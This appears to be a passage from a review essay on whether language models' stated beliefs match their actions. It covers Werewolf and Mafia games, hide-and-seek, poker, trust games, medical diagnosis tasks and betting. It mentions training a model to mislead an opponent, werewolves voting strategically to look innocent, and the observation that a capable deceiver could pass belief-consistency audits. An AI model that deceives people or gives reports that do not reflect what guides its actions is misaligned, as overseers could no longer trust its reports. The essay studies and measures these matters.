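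The study covered 40 open configurations, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, and six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before the message, models in every size group rated actual werewolves as more suspicious than actual villagers. The difference was 0.80 points for the smallest open models, about 1.3 for the largest open models and 2.01 for the closed models. The next table shows how much the message raised suspicion of the accused player.

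| Accuser, as rated beforehand | Open models: accuser is a villager | Open models: accuser is a werewolf | Closed models: accuser is a villager | Closed models: accuser is a werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

("Villager" here includes everyone on the village side.) Yang and colleagues treat the first row as a weakness, because the models believed trusted accusers even when those accusers were werewolves. This seems too harsh, since the observer can't see the accuser's role. Two equally trusted accusers should have about the same influence, unless something in the message gives the werewolf away. If the model was wrong to trust a werewolf, it made that mistake before the accusation.

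The last row is better evidence of a mistake. Suppose that werewolves never accuse each other and otherwise choose their targets at random, and that villagers are twice as likely to accuse a given werewolf as a given villager. In a game with seven players and two werewolves, an observer on the village side who is 90% sure that the accuser is a villager should raise the probability that the accused is a werewolf from 38% to 52%. If the observer is only 20% sure, the probability should fall from 24% to 12%, because the accuser is probably a werewolf and werewolves accuse only villagers.

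When the open models distrusted the accuser, they became more suspicious of the accused on average, which is the wrong direction. Those with at least 30 billion parameters did slightly better, with a shift of −0.12 when the distrusted accuser was a werewolf. The closed models' beliefs moved clearly in the right direction. The seven-point scale doesn't correspond to probabilities, so the example can show only which way a belief should move, not how far.

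### Why votes differ from suspicions

In the 32 DeepSeek games, players on the villagers' side voted for the person they had just named as their top suspect 64.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for random votes. In the separate batch of 30 games, the rate was 86.3% (176 of 204 votes). When players named their top suspect after voting, the rate in the 32 games rose to 95.1%, perhaps because they were justifying their votes.

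High agreement between reports and votes is weak evidence that the beliefs are accurate. GPT-4o mini's players voted for their top suspect 83.2% of the time, although they never identified mafia members more often than chance. Agreement can also arise because the report and the vote both follow the discussion. In the 32 DeepSeek games, predicting that everyone would vote for the most accused player was right 58.8% of the time, and there were too few votes to distinguish this from the reports' 64.9%. The reports did improve on the transcript in the 30-game batch, where they predicted 85.6% of the votes that both methods covered, against 78.1% for the best rule based on the transcript.

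Random variation may explain much of the disagreement between reports and votes. If a player's top suspect differs between repeated answers 34.8% of the time, a player that forms a fresh opinion when it votes will match its earlier report only about 65% of the time, even if it always votes for its top suspect at that moment. This is almost exactly the observed rate, but the match is partly a coincidence, since answers were more stable in round 1, for which the same calculation gives 79%. Wolff and Folli explain people's inconsistency in the same way.

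A player's reports can also conflict with each other. In one game, a player called Bailey ranked Gray as the most suspicious person but labelled Gray a villager with a confidence of 75. Bailey later voted for Gray, which fits the ranking but not the label. Gray had correctly labelled Logan as mafia and Bailey as a villager, but then voted for Bailey.

Gray's vote may not have been a mistake. The best vote depends on the other players' votes as well as on the voter's own suspicions, so it can be for someone other than the top suspect. Suppose one mafia member is left, and a villager thinks there is a 50% chance that it is Ann, 40% that it is Ben and 10% that it is Cat. The other four players have already voted, two for Ben and two for Cat, and the game breaks ties at random. If the villager votes for Ann, the tie stands and the group has a 25% chance of eliminating the mafia member. If the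 villager votes for Ben, the chance is 40%.

What a vote shows about a player's beliefs also depends on the player's side. *Mafia*, a mathematical study of the game, treats the mafia as a group that decides in its shared interest. Its members know one another's roles, so their votes don't show how well they infer roles. DeepSeek's mafia players voted for someone they had labelled as mafia 29.6% of the time, close to the 25.2% expected from random votes. Karpov and colleagues attribute this to unwillingness to vote against a partner. For GPT-4o mini, the figure was 69.2%. Its mafia players may have voted against their partners, or they may have stayed in character when questioned and labelled innocent players as mafia.

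Voting against a partner can be a good move for a werewolf, because other players treat votes as evidence. In a Werewolf transcript from *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), players spend most of the second day's discussion on who voted for the player exiled on the first. One player says there are probably werewolves among those voters, and others ask two of them to explain themselves. A werewolf who votes against a partner who will be exiled anyway loses little and looks more innocent the next day.

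Players on the village side also have reasons to hide what they know. The seer, who can check one player's role each night, may know for certain who a werewolf is and still avoid voting for them, since an unexplained vote could reveal the seer to the werewolves. But staying quiet can leave the seer under more suspicion. Agarwal and colleagues found that other players' suspicion of the seer averaged 57.2% before it revealed its results and 48.5% afterwards.

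A player who expects to be eliminated may vote for whoever could be eliminated instead. Such votes may be common among language models, because they overestimate how much others suspect them. In the 30-game batch, players predicted 1,105 times that a particular opponent suspected them, while the opponents' own reports showed suspicion 420 times. A defensive vote based on this error would be a reasonable response to a false belief about the other players' opinions, not about their roles.

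*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts departures from a belief into three kinds: harmful mistakes, justified overrides and strategic moves such as a werewolf's vote against a teammate. The agents received a computed belief about the roles and acted in line with it only about 21% of the time, but the researchers have not yet classified these departures on a large scale. Doing so would require knowing the best vote, which in Mafia is possible only in special cases. The paper *Mafia* found an optimal strategy for the game without detectives (the equivalent of the seer). The strategy is randomised, so a player who follows it could vote differently on two occasions with the same belief. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (2026) proves which strategies are optimal with one mafia member and one detective, and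 describes the general question as open.

Replaying a game from the vote gives a rough idea of whether a different vote would have helped. Karpov and colleagues took three decisions in which a player had correctly named a mafia member but voted for someone innocent, and continued each game from 20 different versions of the player's statement, some with a different vote. The villagers won 3 of these 60 continuations, compared with 17 of 60 from three decisions chosen at random, so the first three games may already have been nearly lost. With one continuation per version, the replays can't separate the effect of the vote from luck.

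Researchers can remove some of the strategic reasons a model might have for voting against its own suspicions by changing the question. Smolin and Wilder, who find that one inferred belief predicts most of a capable model's Werewolf decisions, question the model from the position of a player who is not a werewolf. One of their questions is whether it would vote to eliminate a particular player if this were the last round. Nobody will use a last-round vote as evidence later, and the player has no secret left to protect, so a vote against the model's own suspicions is harder to explain as strategy.

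## Whether stating or receiving a belief changes play

A model's report can match its move without having guided it. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's belief about its opponent through its written reasoning, in games where both players repeatedly cooperate or defect. Some opponents played tit-for-tat, copying the model's last move. When the model recognised this, it learned to cooperate, but in almost half of the rounds it reached the wrong conclusion about the opponent. The paper suggests that identifying the opponent helps the model choose well. But the model's moves could also affect its belief. If the model defects for any reason, a tit-for-tat opponent defects back, and the record of mutual defection starts to resemble a game against an opponent who always defects. The earlier defections could then explain both the wrong belief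 and the next defection.

To find out whether a belief guides play, an experimenter has to change the belief and see whether the play changes. The model can state a belief before it moves, or the prompt can supply a correct belief, a wrong one or none. A common kind of wrong belief is a shuffled one, which has the same format as the correct belief but was correct in a different game or at a different moment.

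| Comparison | What a change in play suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a belief first, or only moving | Forming or writing the belief affects the move | A longer answer or a new format |
| Correct belief, or none | The model can use information it lacked or had ignored | The presence of extra text |
| Correct belief, or shuffled | The content of the belief matters | The shuffled belief does harm, which exaggerates the benefit of the correct one |
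| Model's own belief, or shuffled | The model's own belief reaches its move | The same harm from the shuffled belief |

A model that acts on a belief given in its prompt might never form that belief on its own, so these tests are more direct evidence of what a model can use than of what it normally does.

Written reasoning can direct a model's move. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a locked door. When they replaced its reasoning with reasoning from a different decision, its choice followed the transplanted text, while editing its activations gave only limited control. But the reasoning can contain plans as well as beliefs, so the transplant doesn't show which mattered. The model also tended to settle on an action about halfway through its reasoning. In 753 decisions it announced a choice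 in words, and its preference had almost always settled before the announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. Anything it wrote about the grid after its preference settled is unlikely to have determined the choice.

### Hide-and-seek with known beliefs

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested several of these interventions in a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Both players choose 0 or 1 at the same time. The seeker wins a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. The main opponents are programs that learn from the model's moves. The simplest estimates how often the model plays each action, and the more advanced ones also estimate how the model is learning about them. Before each round, the researchers know exactly what probability the program assigns to the model playing 1, and the probability that the program itself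 will play 1.

The hidden variable here is therefore the opponent's belief. Suppose the opponent thinks there is a 70% chance the model will play 1. If the opponent is the seeker, it will probably play 1, so the model should hide by playing 0. If the opponent is the hider, it will probably play 0, so the model should seek by playing 0. In either role, the model's best move is the one the opponent thinks is less likely.

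The researchers took 54 decisions from six recorded matches and gave GPT-5.4 one of three versions of the opponent's belief: the model's own estimate, the true value, or a value from another match. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 decisions (66.7%) when given its own estimate and in 52 (96.3%) when given the true value.

The content of the belief mattered. On average, the true belief saved 0.30 points per decision compared with a shuffled one and 0.19 compared with the model's own estimate, so the model's own estimates did about 0.11 points better than shuffled beliefs. Those estimates may have helped the model choose, or they may only have misled it less. The two explanations can't be separated because there was no condition without a belief. Using the true value is also easier than it sounds, since the model only has to do what the opponent doesn't expect. When Sobotka and colleagues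 added decoded beliefs to their prompts, payoffs did not reliably improve, but those beliefs contained errors and many of the games had a dominant action.

Asking GPT-5.4 to work out the opponent's belief for itself was much less useful. In 24 other matches, GPT-5.4 either forecast only the opponent's next move or also stated what it thought the opponent believed. The forecast's mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true probability) was 0.064 without the belief question and 0.059 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A six-match pilot had suggested a larger improvement, from 0.050 to 0.041.

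When GPT-5.4 was told exactly how the opponent learned, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. A predictor trained on other matches had an error of only 0.019, so the recorded moves did contain useful information, although the predictor had also learned from its training how these opponents behave. GPT-5.4's difficulty therefore seems to lie in using the moves to infer how the opponent learns.

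The model's reports of the opponent's belief had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for always answering 50%. The typical errors were about 16 and 11 percentage points. The reports can still be useful, because a less accurate report can indicate the right move when an answer of 50% doesn't favour either one. For example, if the true value is 55%, a report of 80% has a much larger error than an answer of 50%, but it is on the correct side of 50%.

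In live games, stating a prediction before moving affected models very differently. Each model was asked to give the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and its own best action before its final action. GPT-5.4's share of rounds won as hider rose by 9.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 14.1) in 50-round matches against the most advanced of the three main learning programs. Its gain of 1.7 points as seeker could be due to chance. Qwen2.5-32B's share fell by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a simple opponent that repeats a winning move and switches after a loss. That comparison used older runs with some differences in the prompts, so wording may account for part of the drop.

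Checking only whether a model plays the action it names as best can also miss errors in how it responds to its own prediction. In 2,000 decisions, Qwen2.5-7B always played the action it had just named as best. But as seeker, it named the right response to its own prediction only 39.4% of the time, compared with 95.9% as hider. It apparently tended to name the opposite of the predicted move in both roles, which is correct only for the hider.

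### Training for better play

Fine-tuning improved a model's play without making its belief reports accurate. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples of the best action. Against the most advanced of the main opponents, the untrained model lost an average of 13.5 points per match as seeker, while the fine-tuned one won 2.3. As hider, its average loss shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A second version, also trained to write out the intermediate steps, improved in both roles too. When the researchers asked this second version for the opponent's belief in six matches, its mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for a constant guess. Further training that included the opponent's belief as a target only reduced the error to about 0.015.

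The improvement in play may not have required any belief about the opponent. A player who flips a fair coin every round breaks even on average against any opponent in this game. The untrained model lost heavily because the opponent could predict it, and training may have done little more than make it less predictable. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct predictions and actions, had large wins of 38 and 33 points against the opponent that switches after a loss, but a fixed habit can beat such a simple rule. Against the advanced learner, the same version scored only 1.0 and 0.5.

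Training can improve beliefs and play together when success depends more directly on the belief. In *Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), a model has to mislead an opponent who wants private information and already knows part of it. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correctly estimating what the opponent knew raised its success rate from 13% to 41%, and rewarding it only for success raised the accuracy of its estimates from 13% to 35%. A lie that contradicts what the opponent knows will probably fail, so this task has no equivalent of the coin flip.

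*EpiAgent* (2026) trains a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to guess its opponent's playing style and then choose an action based on that guess. After training, the researchers replaced its guesses with a random style or the true one. In a five-round version of Kuhn Poker, its average reward as first player was 0.05 with a random style, 0.18 with its own guess and 0.23 with the true style. The order was the same when it played second and in a bargaining game, though in one bargaining role its reward was barely higher with its own guess than with a random style (0.43 against 0.41). Since only the guess changed, this is good evidence that the model's stated belief affected its play. But the model had been trained to act on such guesses, so the result may not carry over to models without that training.

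### Beliefs supplied to Werewolf players

Gao and colleagues supplied beliefs to players in nine-player Werewolf. A separate program with hand-written rules turned claims, votes and deaths into probabilities for each role, and each player's prompt included a summary. The village side won 39.0% of 200 games with these beliefs and 20.5% of 200 games without them. The two sets of games used the same random seeds, so each game with beliefs can be paired with one without. The village side won only with the beliefs in 58 pairs and only without them in 21, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

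It isn't clear that the content of the beliefs caused the improvement. The prompt without beliefs still included instructions for using them, which may have made those players worse than players with an ordinary prompt. The researchers also did not test shuffled beliefs, so plausible but wrong probabilities might have helped too.

The low match between actions and beliefs (about 21%) counts only actions aimed at the top suspect and pools both sides. The match was 37% when only the village side received beliefs and 9% when only the werewolves did. Werewolves know their partners, so their beliefs usually rank a partner first, and they have good reason not to target that partner. The pooled figure therefore understates how often villagers' actions agreed with the beliefs. But even 37% doesn't show that villagers used the beliefs, because they might have suspected the same people anyway. The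 program can calculate beliefs without showing them, so it would be useful to compare the 37% with the match for villagers who never saw the beliefs.

Giving beliefs to the village alone raised its win rate from 20.5% to 25.3%, while giving them to the werewolves alone raised the village's win rate to 31.3%. If these two effects add up, more than half of the improvement came from the werewolves playing worse. A list naming their own partners as the main suspects may have distracted them. The difference between 25.3% and 31.3% could be due to chance, though, because each figure comes from 150 games.

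With beliefs, witches made fewer mistakes with their poison, which can kill one player. They poisoned 7 werewolves both with and without beliefs, but the number of village-side players they poisoned was 4 with beliefs, compared with 22 without. Even if each of the 18 avoided mistakes had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only about half of the 37 extra wins.

The researchers also tried a prompt that told players more forcefully to follow the beliefs. The match between actions and beliefs rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village side won 36.2% of 80 games instead of 41.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Acting on the top suspicion more often would not help much when the next suspect is almost as likely to be a werewolf.

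### Feeding a model's expectations back to it

The Werewolf beliefs came from a separate program, but in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model sees its own expectations. They used a version of the trust game in which the first player can send any whole number of dollars up to $10. They asked three older models how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount sent, then had the models play 50 invented characters. These expectations are about the characters' behaviour, not an opponent's hidden card, but the method for testing whether they guide behaviour is the same.

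For each trait, the researchers ranked the groups once by expected generosity and once by actual generosity. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings were identical, and 0 means they were unrelated. In some tests they added the model's expectations to the role-play prompt. In others they added an altered version of those expectations and measured how closely the role-play results matched it.

| Expectations in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
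|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two Llama models acted more in line with their own expectations when they could see them, while Gemma acted less in line with its own. Mannekote and colleagues conclude that imposing altered expectations undermines consistency, but the correlation would fall somewhat even if the models ignored the altered text. The slightly and heavily altered expectations had correlations of 0.80 and 0.20 with the originals, and Llama 70B's unprompted behaviour had a correlation of 0.50 with the originals. If its behaviour didn't change at all, it would therefore have a correlation of roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with the slightly altered expectations and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 with the heavily altered ones. The observed values, 0.30 and 0.20,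 are close to these, so Llama 70B may have ignored the imposed expectations.

If so, it is odd that the same model responded to its own. The model may follow text only when it already agrees with what the text says, or the rise from 0.50 to 0.80 may be noise. The data are limited because some traits divide the 50 characters into only a few groups. Citizenship has two groups, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1.

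In a further test, the models predicted how much they would send to a partner in later rounds. In most cases the predictions became less accurate the further ahead the round was, up to six rounds, even though the partner's strategy was fixed and known.

### Written models of an opponent

Some agents keep written descriptions of their opponents and consult them before acting. An early example is Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, which used GPT-4. The agent writes several hypotheses about an opponent's strategy, such as "always plays rock", and uses each to predict what the opponent will do next. It then updates each hypothesis's value V:

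V ← V + 0.3 (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. Once a hypothesis's value reaches 0.7, the agent bases its plans on that hypothesis. Starting from zero, this takes four correct predictions in a row (0.30, 0.51, 0.66, 0.76). A single wrong prediction always takes the value below 0.7, because even a value of 1 falls to 0.4. Until a hypothesis reaches 0.7, the agent uses the latest one it has written.

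In a version of rock, paper, scissors, the agent's rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information and became consistently high after a hypothesis qualified. This is weak evidence that the hypothesis improved play, because a hypothesis qualifies only when the opponent has become predictable, and a predictable opponent is easier to beat by any method. Removing parts of the system is a better test, and agents that scored their hypotheses did better than agents that always used the latest one. Scoring affects play only by changing which hypothesis the planner reads, so the text must have influenced the plans. The benefit may still come partly from keeping the same hypothesis for longer, which would make the agent's strategy steadier. Cross and colleagues could test this by having the agent keep a hypothesis chosen at random.

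*Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026) studied the notes that poker agents wrote for themselves. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 20 sessions of up to 100 hands each, and in half of the sessions they could keep a file of notes between hands. Their notes progressed from simple labels such as "aggressive player" to predictions about how an opponent would act in a given situation, and some agents wrote about what their opponents thought of them. Lin and Hou found no such models of opponents in the sessions without memory, and concluded that agents need memory to develop them.

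That conclusion is too strong. The researchers looked for opponent models in the memory files, but they had told the agents without memory not to create any files. Those agents could have formed views about their opponents during play without leaving anything to grade. The agents with memory may also have needed less initiative than the paper suggests, since the researchers told those without poker advice to track their opponents.

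Agents with memory did play differently. When both groups had the same poker advice, the opening decisions of agents with memory matched a standard cautious strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents without memory. This shows an effect of the whole memory condition, including its different instructions, but doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent descriptions. Swapping the opponents' names in the notes would test the descriptions more directly, because the amount and style of the text would stay the same.

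Lin and Hou instead compared how agents played against an opponent before and after first writing a label for that opponent. Their measure of behavioural change averaged 0.51, compared with 0.27 for agents without memory at arbitrary points in the game, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). An agent may also write a label just after an opponent does something unusual, which would give it reason to change its play even if it wrote nothing. Stronger wording tended to go with opponents who differed more from the rest of the table, but only 31 of 56 labels (55.4%) had the direction of the difference right, so an agent that followed its notes faithfully might have gained little from them.

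## Testing whether one belief explains both reports and decisions

Yamin and colleagues test whether some near-rational decision-maker, with some set of payoffs, could hold the beliefs a model reports and still make the model's decisions. Smolin and Wilder ask whether a single number per case can predict a model's answers to 16 different questions. Both find that strong models' reports fit their decisions fairly well. By contrast, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) finds that models often bet against their own forecasts. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things as acting on a belief.

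### What a decision can add to a report

In Yamin and colleagues' tasks, the hidden variable is whether a patient has a condition. Suppose the model gives this a probability of p, and let u(a, 1) and u(a, 0) be the payoffs of action a with and without the condition. A near-rational agent picks the probabilities of its actions, q, that maximise

Σ q_a [p u(a, 1) + (1 − p) u(a, 0)] − C(q)

The part in square brackets is the expected payoff of action a, and C is a cost that can make the agent mix its actions instead of always taking the best one. The logit rule is a special case. The payoffs can be anything, as long as they depend only on the action and the patient's true condition. Without that restriction, any behaviour would count as rational. For example, payoffs that depended on age could explain why a model diagnosed every patient over 50.

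The sufficiency test follows from this definition. Once an observer knows the model's belief, its decision should carry no further information about the truth:

P(a | p, condition) = P(a | p)

The evidence about a patient can affect the agent's decision only by changing p. If two patients have the same p, the agent chooses each action with the same probability for both, so any difference between its two decisions is due to chance and can't depend on which patient is ill. This also holds for agents that dislike risk or distort probabilities, if they do so in the same way for every patient with the same p.

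Suppose a model reports a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients and then makes these decisions:

| Decision | Has the condition | Does not have it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Clear | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| All patients | 60 | 140 | 30% |

The reports are perfectly calibrated, because 60 of the 200 patients have the condition. But the patients the model diagnosed are three times as likely to have it as those it cleared. If the reported 30% had reflected all the information the model used, about 30% of each group would have the condition, or 24 of the 80 diagnosed and 36 of the 120 cleared. A forecaster who saw only the reports would have an average squared error of 0.21. Seeing the decisions as well could reduce that error to 0.183, an improvement of 13%.

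A model can fail this test without concealing anything, because random error in its reports is enough to make its decisions add information. Suppose it accurately estimates a 20% chance of the condition for half the patients and a 40% chance for the other half, and it diagnoses anyone whose estimate is above 30%. If each report is randomly 10 points too high or too low, a report of 30% could come from either group. Among patients with that report, 40% of those it diagnoses and 20% of those it clears will have the condition.

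### Whether decisions move with the report

A model that reported random probabilities and made random decisions would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks whether decisions shift in a consistent direction as the reported probability rises.

Let d_a = u(a, 1) − u(a, 0), the extra payoff from action a when the patient has the condition. This is presumably high for diagnosing and low for clearing. For any two beliefs with p < p′, the test requires

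Σ q_a(p) d_a ≤ Σ q_a(p′) d_a

The inequality holds because the agent must prefer its own mix of actions at each belief. At p it likes q(p) at least as much as q(p′), and at p′ it likes q(p′) at least as much as q(p). Adding the two conditions cancels the costs and leaves

(p′ − p) [Σ q_a(p′) d_a − Σ q_a(p) d_a] ≥ 0

Since p′ is larger than p, the part in square brackets can't be negative. With two actions, one of them therefore never becomes less common as the probability rises.

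In the tasks, the model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. One of these three actions may become more common and then less common. The last column of this invented example gives Σ q_a d_a, where d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for ruling the condition out.

| Reported probability | Diagnose | Defer | Clear | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.22 |
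| 50% | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.54 |
| 80% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.86 |

Deferring peaks in the middle, but the sum rises steadily, so the model passes. The researchers don't know the real values of d. They search for the values between 0 and 1 that make the smallest rise between neighbouring rows as large as possible. Here that rise is 0.32. If it were negative, no payoffs could make the decisions fit the reports.

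Yamin and colleagues also prove the converse. If a model passes both tests, some near-rational agent who held the reported beliefs would produce the same pattern of reports, decisions and outcomes. No other test that uses only these data, without assumptions about payoffs, could distinguish the model from that agent. Passing doesn't establish that the model holds the beliefs, and a sufficiently capable deceiver could also pass.

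### Four medical tasks

Two of the four tasks use real data. In one, the language model uses details such as age and electrocardiogram findings to judge whether a patient has structural heart disease. In the other, it uses answers to an American health survey to judge whether the respondent has diabetes or prediabetes. The other two tasks draw their cases from probability models that a paediatrics specialist built for children with fever and for crying infants, who may have colic. The researchers ran 200 cases per task, five times each.

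All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly they failed, the researchers trained one forecaster to predict the true condition from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the reported probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error.

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
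|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 7% | 2% | 1% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22% | −3% | 2% | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 11% | 5% | 30% | 15% |

The negative figure means the forecaster did slightly worse with the extra information, probably because it learned from noise. Only eight of the 16 improvements have a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

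Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but for heart disease, every model's decisions added a good deal to its reports. A score near zero can also be uninformative. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored zero on both tests for diabetes, but a model that gave nearly every patient the same decision would score zero too.

The forecasting comparison is probably a better guide than the count of 16 failures. A patient's five runs share one true outcome, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers kept each patient's runs together when they trained the forecasters, but they don't describe doing so for the pass-or-fail version, which may therefore detect links too easily.

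Random variation in the reports probably accounts for some of the failures. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the standard deviation of each model's answers averaged 9 to 11 percentage points. Correcting the reports for miscalibration did not help, and often made the failure look larger. This is to be expected, since the correction can merge different reports into one value but can't add information that a report lacks.

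Models did better on the monotonicity test. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly passed, six were compatible with no movement, and one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, narrowly failed. Llama had a higher average score than GPT-5 with high reasoning, although its decisions revealed three times as much beyond its reports as GPT-5's did. A model's decisions can therefore follow its reports in the right direction even when the reports leave out much of what it used to decide.

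Yamin and colleagues separately checked whether the reports obeyed the laws of probability. If a model gives a probability of 20% for a man and 40% for an otherwise identical woman, and rates both sexes equally likely, it should give 30% when the patient's sex isn't stated. The models' errors on such questions were usually much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this test, so incoherent probabilities can still predict decisions fairly well.

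### Sixteen answers and one number

Smolin and Wilder model the noise in reports. They ask nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a particular Werewolf player is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average response. In three of the questions, they ask how likely the event is, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". In the other 13, they ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. They ask each question separately and tell the language model to reason before answering.

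For each case, the researchers assume that the model has a single belief z between 0 and 1. Its numerical report varies at random around z. For a decision, the probability P of a yes is given by

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z))

The values of α and β differ between questions, but β is always positive, so a higher belief makes a yes more likely. The threshold for a question is the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no. For example, if β is 2 and α is 2.77, the threshold is 20%. The model then chooses yes 16% of the time when z is 10%, and 94% of the time when z is 50%.

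The researchers fitted these relationships on about 80% of the cases. For each remaining case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the answers. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance. For a vote, they took every pair of cases in which the model voted to eliminate one player but not the other, and measured how often the prediction was higher for the player it voted to eliminate. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

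Highly capable models had concordances between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Predictions for the most capable models also remained accurate when the researchers fitted the relationships on two of the three areas and tested them on the third. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions, which it should have done if reports and decisions had depended on two different estimates.

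For the best models, the numerical report alone recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. This percentage counts only concordance above 0.5. For example, if all the answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the report alone gave 0.86, the report would recover 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%.

These are strong results, but easy comparisons raise concordance. A 70-year-old with diabetes and high blood pressure looks more likely to have kidney disease than a healthy 25-year-old under almost any rule, so a model could rank the two consistently without a precise belief about either. Smolin and Wilder also kept only cases in which they could read all 16 answers. This excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, and its answers may have been least orderly in those cases.

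The researchers also ran a version of the sufficiency test that used the inferred belief, z, instead of the report. They measured how much a decision and the truth still varied together once z was known, as a share of how common the event was. The invented table of 200 patients would score 27%, while highly capable models averaged below 5%. This suggests that the model's other answers also contain much of the information a decision adds to a single report. The test is somewhat lenient, though, because the researchers inferred z from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing.

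### The same choice in three framings

Twelve of the 13 decisions come in matched sets. One question tells the model to vote against a player if the probability that the player is a werewolf is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains four points if the player is a werewolf and loses one if not. A third has the model decide on a vote when missing a werewolf is four times as costly as eliminating an innocent player. For someone who wants the best average result, all three call for the same decision. With a gain of r points and a loss of 1, the bet has an expected value of

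rp − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 1 / (r + 1). The researchers used gains of 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then compared these thresholds with the ones they had inferred from each model's choices. Of the three models they show, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B. Weaker models' thresholds also shifted with the framing, often requiring a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another framing. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could justify such a difference. They conclude that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities or apply the stated rule to them.

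The questions cover only part of the probability scale. A model that is 60% sure and one that is 90% sure should both answer yes to all twelve, because no threshold is above a third. The threshold questions also come close to asking for a probability outright, since a model that reasons first can write down an estimate and compare it with 20%. If a model does this, agreement shows that it can apply a rule to its own estimate, but is weaker evidence that the same estimate would guide a choice when nobody mentions probabilities.

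### Variation between lines of reasoning

A model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion each time. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each area without requiring a number. They sampled five separate pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece.

About half of the variance in a model's answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning it had written. For example, if its answers for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences in reasoning would contribute a standard deviation of about 7 points, and answers that followed the same reasoning would still have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

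In another test, the researchers sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all 16 questions after each. A model's answers after one piece of reasoning could usually be predicted to some extent from its answers after other pieces about the same case. Answers given after the same piece were generally better predictors, sometimes by a lot. So a model's beliefs about a case are partly stable and partly formed during a particular run.

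This complicates the comparison in the medical tasks, where the report and the decision come from separate conversations. A model that reaches an estimate of 20% in one conversation and 40% in the other may act sensibly on each estimate and still fail the sufficiency test. Wolff and Folli explain people's inconsistent choices in the same way.

### Bets against stated forecasts

Pal and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked that the models could bet sensibly on a fair coin when a market gave heads a probability of 25%. Someone with $100 who wants the highest average return should bet all of it on heads. Someone whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their money should bet a third of it, or (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25). GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every amount exactly right, and only Gemma 2 9B ever bet on the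 wrong side.

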